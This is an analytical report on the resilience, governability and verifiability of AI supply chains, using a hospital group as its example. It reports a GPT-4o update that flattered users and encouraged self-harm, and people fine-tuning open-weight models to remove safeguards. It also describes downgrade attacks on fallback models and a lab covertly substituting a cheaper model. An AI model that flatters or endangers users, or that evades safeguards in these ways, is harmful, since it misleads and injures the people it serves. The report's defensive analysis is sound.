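In some ways this was an easy loss to handle. The department had months of notice, the old model kept running in the meantime, and Anthropic had offered to help with the move. The loss came from a political decision. The department had feared instead that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the California court found undisputed evidence that the company could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. Similarly, a hospital group that plans only for outages would be unprepared if a regulator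 banned its supplier. A contract with a second supplier would help in both cases.

### What European rules require

The European Union already requires financial firms to plan for losing a technology supplier. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires an exit strategy for each outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider, or bring them in-house, without disrupting its business. It must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically.

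Article 30 of DORA requires contracts for these services to include a transition period during which the provider keeps supplying them. DORA also requires all but the smallest firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year.

A bank therefore needs an exit plan for any hosted model it uses for a critical function, such as detecting fraud. DORA does not apply to hospitals, but the hospital group could copy these terms into its contracts. The terms would not protect the group completely, since a bankrupt lab cannot honour a transition period and a government ban could override one. DORA also sets no standard for how closely a substitute model's answers must match the original's.

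Article 15 of the EU AI Act is much less specific. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Redundancy, which can include backup or fail-safe plans, "may" provide robustness, so a provider could comply without a second model if it had another good way to handle faults. The article's requirements are among the postponed high-risk duties.

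### Five measures of resilience

Recovery time runs from the start of the disturbance, not its discovery, until the function returns to a stated level, such as 90% of letters going out on time with their doses checked.

Quality retained compares the fallback's results with normal results on the same cases. If the usual checking model catches 95% of planted errors and the substitute catches 76%, the substitute retains 80% of the quality. The hospital should also report both catch rates, because 80% sounds reassuring even though the share of errors that reach patients has risen from 5% to 24%.

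An organization can measure its preparation by the share of its critical functions whose fallback has recently passed a test. Suppose the hospital group has 20 critical functions that use AI. Sixteen have a written fallback, staff have tested nine of those in the past year, and seven passed. The group should report that seven of 20, or 35%, have a fallback that passed a test in the past year. Reporting seven passes in nine tests would give 78% and leave out the 11 functions with no recently tested fallback.

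Supplier concentration shows how much the hospital would lose at once. The usual measure is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares of all the suppliers:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

*H* equals 1 when one supplier has everything and 1/*n* when *n* suppliers have equal shares. Dividing 1 by *H* therefore gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same *H*. The table uses invented figures for a smaller group with ten functions.

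| Layer | Functions that depend on each supplier | *H* | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 4, 3 and 3 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Clouds | 8 and 2 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Chips | 10 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Each layer needs a separate figure, because an average would hide the risk that losing one cloud could stop eight functions at once. Even when the index is low, every function may lack a fallback. If the group spread its ten functions over ten labs, *H* for models would fall to 0.1, but each function would still stop whenever its lab did.

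Lost service combines the depth of a failure with its length. Bruneau, Chang and colleagues (2003) proposed a measure of this kind for earthquakes in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*. On a graph of service over time, it is the area between the recovery curve and the line for full service:

Lost service = ∫ (1 − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*

Here *Q*(*t*) is the fraction of normal service at time *t*. Suppose the hospital's service falls to 40% of normal for three hours and then recovers at a steady rate over the next two. In the first three hours the hospital loses 60% of its service, or 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 hours' worth. During the recovery the loss falls from 60% to zero, averaging 30%, which adds 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 hours. The five-hour disturbance is therefore equivalent to a complete outage of 2.4 hours.

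The hospital also has to clear the backlog. If the wards can work at 110% of their normal rate, catching up on 2.4 hours of letters takes another 24 hours, so some patients' letters may still be late long after the graph has returned to 100%.

A complete shutdown for 2.4 hours and a 10% reduction for 24 hours lose the same amount of service, but the hospital might barely notice the second. The result also depends on what counts as service. If the hospital counted every letter sent, a faulty checking model would cause no measured loss. It should count only letters whose doses have been properly checked.

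### What drills miss

All these measures except concentration depend at least partly on drills, and a drill is usually easier to handle than a real failure. Someone announces when a drill starts, whereas a checking model that gets worse without anyone noticing may run for weeks before anyone thinks of switching. A drill also tends to end after a few hours. Doctors who can dictate letters for an afternoon may not be able to do it for a month, and the extra work would come on top of whatever else the emergency had caused.

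During a drill, the hospital is often the only customer moving to the second lab. In a real outage, thousands of others may move at once, and the lab might limit how many requests each can send. The hospital could ask for reserved capacity, but it would have to pay for that capacity all year, and it can't easily test whether the lab has promised the same capacity to others.

Planners also choose which component to switch off, so they test only the dependencies they know about. If the Pentagon had rehearsed replacing Claude in Maven, it would have learned about the prompts that needed rewriting but not about contractors' software that used Claude without the department's knowledge. A more revealing drill would block all traffic to one supplier and see what stops working. Doing this on a live hospital ward could harm patients, so the group would have to run the drill on a copy of its systems,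 and the copy would lack any connections its engineers had overlooked.

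## How the three properties help and obstruct one another, and whether they can be scored together

Drills and indicators measure verifiability, governability and resilience separately, but each often depends on another, and improving one can weaken another.

### Where they support one another

A publisher can recall a faulty model only if it knows which other models descend from it. Without lineage records, nobody could list the models trained on LAION-5B. Switching safely to another model requires testing the substitute beforehand with its own prompts and thresholds. A vendor that orders 50 installations to stop also needs evidence that they stopped.

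Because of these dependencies, success rates multiply. Suppose lineage records identify the owners of 70% of the copies of a faulty model, and the owners of 90% of those copies obey the recall. The recall then takes effect on 63% of all copies, and even perfect obedience would raise that only to 70%.

Resilience also makes it easier to use authority, because an authority that cannot do without a system has little power to turn it off. The Office of Personnel Management could block Claude immediately, while the Pentagon, which had no other model authorised for classified work, took about seven months to stop using it.

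### Open weights and recall

Releasing a model's weights makes the model easier to inspect and harder to lose, but much harder to govern. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) credits the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a near-frontier model. For the hospital group, a stored copy is the only model that no provider can change or retire.

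Publishing a model's weights improves verifiability less than it seems to, because the weights do not show what data the developer trained the model on. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 2025 was the first year that downloads of open-weight models with undisclosed training data exceeded downloads of models that met the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases that illustrate the loss of governability. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing existing copies. Anyone with a copy can also switch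 off any supplied filters or retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to remove safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models are the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse images.

The harm from being unable to recall a model depends on what the model can do, and could be disastrous if it helps people make biological weapons. The developer's last effective decision about such a model is whether to release it, so tests before release should include attempts to retrain it for harm. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests.

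Developers can soften the conflict in several ways, all of them costly:

- **Filtering the training data.** A model cannot easily reveal what it never learned. One filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents. A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when someone gave it a textbook, and another team's attempt to filter data for gpt-oss was ineffective.
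- **Training the model to resist tampering.** In independent tests, even the best of these defences lasted for only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Stronger resistance tends to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.
- **Releasing in stages.** A developer can give a small group access first and withdraw the model if they find a problem. This delays everyone else, and it will miss dangers that emerge later.
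- **Keeping part of the model back.** The developer runs some layers of the model on its own servers, so it can still cut users off. The exchange of data slows every answer, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part.
- **Locking the model to certain chips.** The weights run only on approved, secure hardware, which smaller organisations may be unable to afford.

Staged release looks best for the hospital, because the hospital ends up with a complete copy it can keep. Holding back part of the model restores the developer's control by making users depend on the developer again, so an outage at the developer would also stop the hospital's assistant.

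### One gateway for every model

A hospital group can send all its AI requests through a gateway, a program that checks whether each model is still permitted, records the request and passes it on. An engineer can then stop a faulty model everywhere by changing one setting. Without a gateway, engineers have to find every application that uses the model and may miss some.

But if the gateway fails, the hospital can't reach any model. With two independent suppliers, the hospital would be without a working model for about 13 minutes a year. A gateway that is down 0.1% of the time would raise this to about nine hours. The gateway also holds the passwords for every model, which makes it an attractive target. Some companies use LiteLLM as a gateway, and both of its malicious releases stole credentials.

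A second gateway in an unrelated cloud would reduce the downtime, as long as the two don't share settings or install the same faulty update at the same time, but a stop order would then have to reach both gateways.

Another design lets applications contact the models directly, using permissions that last ten minutes and that the gateway renews every minute. The applications could then keep working during a gateway failure of up to nine minutes, but a model might keep running for ten minutes after an order to stop it. If the wards send 400 letters over a ten-hour day, about seven more letters would go through the faulty model in that time. OpenAI accepts a similar but shorter delay in Control Room.

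The hospital also has to decide what each application does if its permission runs out while the gateway is still down. An agent that orders drugs should stop, but a program that drafts letters for a doctor to read could reasonably continue for an hour.

### Strong evidence from a few chip makers

Attestation by a chip can reveal that the second lab has replaced its checking model, and it takes far less computation than a mathematical proof. But the evidence depends on a few companies, chiefly Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. If someone publishes a maker's keys, every hospital, bank and regulator that relies on them loses its evidence on the same day. Attestation can also give chip makers power over services they do not run. If hospitals refuse to use any model without a valid report, a maker could stop those models by cancelling its certificates, and its government could order it to do so.

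Using more chip makers does not remove the conflict. The hospital could ask for reports from two unrelated makers. If it requires both reports, a forger needs both makers' keys, but the service stops when either maker cancels a certificate. If it accepts either report, the service is more resilient, but a forger needs only one maker's keys.

Evidence from a different source would help more. An auditor inside the lab could use a method such as TOPLOC to recheck a random sample of requests on another maker's hardware. This requires the lab's cooperation and a fairly large sample. If the lab used a cheaper model for 1% of requests, the auditor would need to check about 300 requests for a 95% chance of catching the substitution.

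### Fallbacks that nobody has checked

An emergency is a bad time to test a new model, so a hospital may switch to one it knows less about. Whether it should switch depends on the alternatives. Suppose the hospital uses a model to check 400 letters a day, and four of them contain a dosing error. The usual model catches 95% of such errors, and the substitute catches 76%.

| Choice for the day | Errors that reach family doctors, on average | Other cost |
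|---|---|---|
| Usual checking model | 0.2 | None, but it is unavailable |
| Substitute model | About 1 | More errors to trace afterwards |
| Send letters unchecked | 4 | None |
| Hold every letter | 0 | 400 late letters |

The substitute is better than no check, and it may be better than leaving 400 family doctors without information. But the hospital can make this comparison only if it has measured the 76%. An untested substitute might catch only 30% of the errors, or reject so many correct letters that doctors start ignoring it.

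Attackers can also exploit a weak fallback through what security engineers call a downgrade attack. Someone who can't fool the usual model could force it offline, wait for the hospital to switch and then attack the substitute.

Testing the substitute fully in advance is the best remedy, but the hospital has to pay for the tests even in years with no outage. If it can't afford full tests, it could restrict the substitute to patients on low-risk drugs and have a pharmacist check the rest. Permission to use the substitute could also expire after a day unless a named manager renews it, so that temporary use doesn't become permanent by default. When the usual model returns, it should recheck every letter the substitute approved. That costs little, but some patients may have taken a wrong dose by then.

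### Three ways to combine the scores

A buyer comparing suppliers might want one number that covers all three properties. Suppose an assessor scores two supply chains from 0 to 1 on each property. Chain X gets 0.9 for verifiability, 0.8 for governability and 0.2 for resilience, and chain Y gets 0.6 for all three.

| Rule | Chain X | Chain Y | What makes up for a loss in one property |
|---|---|---|---|
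| Arithmetic mean (add the scores and divide by three) | 0.63 | 0.60 | An equal gain in another |
| Geometric mean (multiply the scores and take the cube root) | 0.52 | 0.60 | A proportional gain in another |
| Minimum (take the lowest score) | 0.20 | 0.60 | Nothing |

With an arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 in one property always offsets a loss of 0.1 in another, however little of either a chain has. A chain that scored 1 for verifiability and governability but 0 for resilience would average 0.67 and still rank above both X and Y.

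Under the geometric mean, doubling one score cancels out halving another, so the same size of gain raises the overall score more when it goes to a lower-scoring property. A zero on any property makes the overall score zero. The minimum counts only the lowest score. That suits a buyer who needs all three properties, but it ignores differences in the other two scores. For example, a chain that scored 0.2 on everything would tie with X, because X's lowest score is also 0.2.

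The rule also affects what suppliers choose to improve. Under the arithmetic mean, X gains 0.03 whether it raises its verifiability from 0.9 to 1.0, perhaps by completing its paperwork, or its resilience from 0.2 to 0.3, so it will probably choose whichever is cheaper. Under the geometric mean, the first change raises X's score from 0.52 to 0.54, while the second raises it to 0.60, level with Y.

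Weights make the result even less stable. X beats Y on the arithmetic mean when all three properties count equally, but if resilience counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, X's score falls to 0.59, below Y's. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains that weights in both kinds of mean set how much of one indicator makes up for a loss in another, although people usually choose them to reflect importance. Equal weights are also a choice, since an index that gave equal weight to six indicators of verifiability and two of resilience would make verifiability count three times as much as resilience.

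### What happened to the Human Development Index

The United Nations has had to defend its choice between these rules for the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. In 2010 it switched the index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean, so that a country could no longer make up for poor health with an equal gain on another scale. Zambrano (2011), in *An Axiomatization of the Human Development Index*, notes that the new version penalises low and uneven achievement, while the old one ignored unevenness.

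Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much income the index's new formula treated as equal to a year of life expectancy. In Zimbabwe, then the poorest country in the index, 52 cents more income per person per year would outweigh the loss of a year of life expectancy. The formula valued an extra year of life over 17,000 times more highly in the richest country than in the poorest.

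Rodríguez, the head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the New HDI Tells Us About Africa*. He argued that a country should care most about what it lacks most. He also said that the index measures capabilities, meaning people's opportunities to lead lives they value, and that extra income adds far more to these in a poor country than in a rich one. On this view, the figures do not represent the value of a life.

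Rodríguez's principle is sensible for supply chains, since a hospital with almost no resilience should usually work on that first. But Ravallion's objection also applies to supply chains. Suppose a chain scores 0.9 for verifiability, 0.8 for governability and 0.02 for resilience. If its resilience rose to 0.03 and its verifiability fell to 0.6, its geometric mean would stay the same. Few buyers would give up a third of a chain's verifiability to gain 0.01 in resilience.

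### Floors and separate scores

A buyer can avoid many of these trades by setting a minimum score for each property. If the minimum is 0.5, X fails because its resilience is too low, and Y passes. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes an index of pluralism in AI, recommends minimums for the overall score, each of its four parts, and the share of information available. For safety-critical purchases, it also recommends using a lower-bound score when some answers are unknown.

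*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly averages AI agents' scores for consistency, predictability and robustness but keeps safety separate, because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% might still have an excellent average.

Combining the three properties into one score is defensible when a particular buyer can say how much of one it would give up for another. A hospital group choosing a vendor for discharge letters, for example, might accept an extra hour of downtime a month in return for the right to inspect the model. A public ranking has to serve buyers who would make different trade-offs, such as an ambulance service and a marketing department, and a single ranking would be wrong for at least one of them. It would be better to publish three scores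 and let each user set a minimum for each.

### How well existing scores have held up

No published index appears to combine these three properties, but several score related ones. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) used 22 yes-or-no questions to score thirteen frameworks for auditing AI from 0 to 5 on governance, operations and audit. Level 4 on all three meant a framework could support continuous, automated checks, and none of the thirteen reached it. NIST's risk management framework scored 2 on governance, 1 on operations and 0 on audit. A framework that stores records on a blockchain scored 4 on operations and 0 on the other two.

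Averaging the scores would have ranked the blockchain framework above NIST's, even though the blockchain framework provides no way to decide which results are acceptable. Lupo and colleagues avoided this by not letting strength in one property make up for weakness in another. They rated their own framework, TAIP, at level 4 on all three properties, and acknowledge that the scale might favour TAIP because the same person designed both.

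TAIP itself uses weighted averages. Its main example is a fictitious firm that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Data protection has a weight of 0.6 and scores 0.85. Resistance to manipulation has a weight of 0.4 and scores 0.77, below the required 0.80, partly because automated attacks succeeded in three of ten attempts. The overall score is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.77, or about 0.818. This exceeds the board's threshold of 0.80, so the system passes as "Green with Exceptions".

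Lupo and colleagues recognise that averages can hide local failures, but they respond that the failed part stays visible and triggers repairs. That is reasonable if the board reads the exceptions, but not if it sees only that the system passed. A geometric mean also gives about 0.82, so it would not have helped. Only a minimum score for each part would have failed the system. The example shows how to calculate the score, but because the firm is fictitious, it can't show whether a higher score predicts fewer failures.

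AI companies' safety scores can depend on the assessor. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' written safety policies against 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Meta (21%) came just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), but another assessor, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that they focused on written commitments, while other assessors also counted research and published test results. Both rankings could be accurate, but a reader who saw only one might mistake it for a general measure of safety.

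The SaferAI raters published their reasons for all 780 individual scores. Readers can therefore dispute the scores, which is especially useful because SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, which came third. Designers of such indexes also have a very large number of criteria to choose from. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) describes an earlier project that reduced 7,741 sometimes conflicting recommendations from 52 documents to 258.

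Other attempts have weaker data. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares ten models on seven indicators, but 13 of the 70 entries are estimates and the rest come from tests with different methods, so the paper rightly puts little emphasis on its rankings. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) adds up panel members' ratings on nine dimensions, but nobody kept the individual ratings, so there is no way to calculate how far the raters agreed. Standard tests can also be unreliable. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that scores on five safety benchmarks depended on how people ran them, and that the benchmarks measured concrete harms much better than harms that depend on values or context.

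The OECD advises designers of an index to compare it with outcomes it ought to predict. Researchers could score the AI assistants used by 100 hospitals, then track outages and faulty models for a year. Hospitals with higher resilience scores should lose fewer hours of service in outages, and those with higher governability scores should stop faulty models sooner. If they did not, changing the weights would probably not fix the index.

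### Nine indicators and how to game them

Until someone runs such a test, separate indicators are more useful than a combined score. The table lists three for each property.

| Property | Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Who should measure it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Successful remakes | Files that an outsider reproduces exactly | Files the outsider tried to reproduce | Outside laboratory | Offer only files that are easy to remake |
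| Verifiability | Known origins | Components with evidence of their parents and training data | All components, including unknown ones | Buyer, using the bill of materials | Leave out awkward components or fill fields with vague text |
| Verifiability | Checks performed | Model downloads whose signatures the deployer checked | All model downloads | Auditor, using server logs | Run the check but ignore failures |
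| Governability | Reach of a stop order | Copies confirmed as stopped within an hour | Estimated number of running copies | Outside assessor | Remove silent copies from the list |
| Governability | Stops on time | Drills that met the time limit | All unannounced drills, including failed ones | Outside assessor | Warn the staff or choose an easy job |
| Governability | Prompt detection | Incidents noticed within a day | All incidents, whenever anyone found them | Regulator or auditor | Stop looking for old incidents |
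| Resilience | Tested fallbacks | Critical functions whose fallback passed a test this year | All critical functions | Deployer, with an outside witness | Reclassify difficult functions as non-critical |
| Resilience | Quality retained | Errors the substitute catches | Errors the usual model catches on the same cases | Outside tester | Choose cases that the usual model handles badly |
| Resilience | Loss of the largest supplier | Functions that continue without it | All functions that use AI | Assessor, on a copy of the systems | Count two services in one cloud as separate suppliers |

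Many of these tricks change the denominator. In the drill with 50 installations, the vendor could raise its reach from 92% to 100% by deleting the four that did not respond from its customer list.

A ratio can also give a high score to an agent that performs poorly. Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's robustness by dividing its accuracy when its tools fail by its normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.8, while one that gets 40% right in both conditions scores 1. Publishing both accuracies alongside the ratio solves this problem.

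A measure can be misleading even when nobody is cheating. *Economies of Open Intelligence* points out that automated tests for vLLM, a program for running models, repeatedly download an old model that few people use, inflating its download count. To reduce such distortions, the paper counts at most one download per user per day, and for some analyses it excludes models more than a year old.

Written promises are especially easy to improve without changing anything else. Stelling and colleagues give more credit for "we will" than for "we may", so a company can raise its score by editing a sentence. They also acknowledge that public scores may encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation. xAI had promised to share its test results, but it released its model Grok 4 without a model card.

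Assessors can make cheating harder by choosing the samples themselves and by attaching a drawback to each trick. To measure detection, an assessor could plant 20 harmless faults in a hospital's systems, so that the total would be known in advance. If staff found 14 within a day, the detection rate would be 70%, and they could not raise it by searching less. A hospital that reclassified a function as non-critical would have to let the assessor switch that function off, without a fallback, in the next drill.
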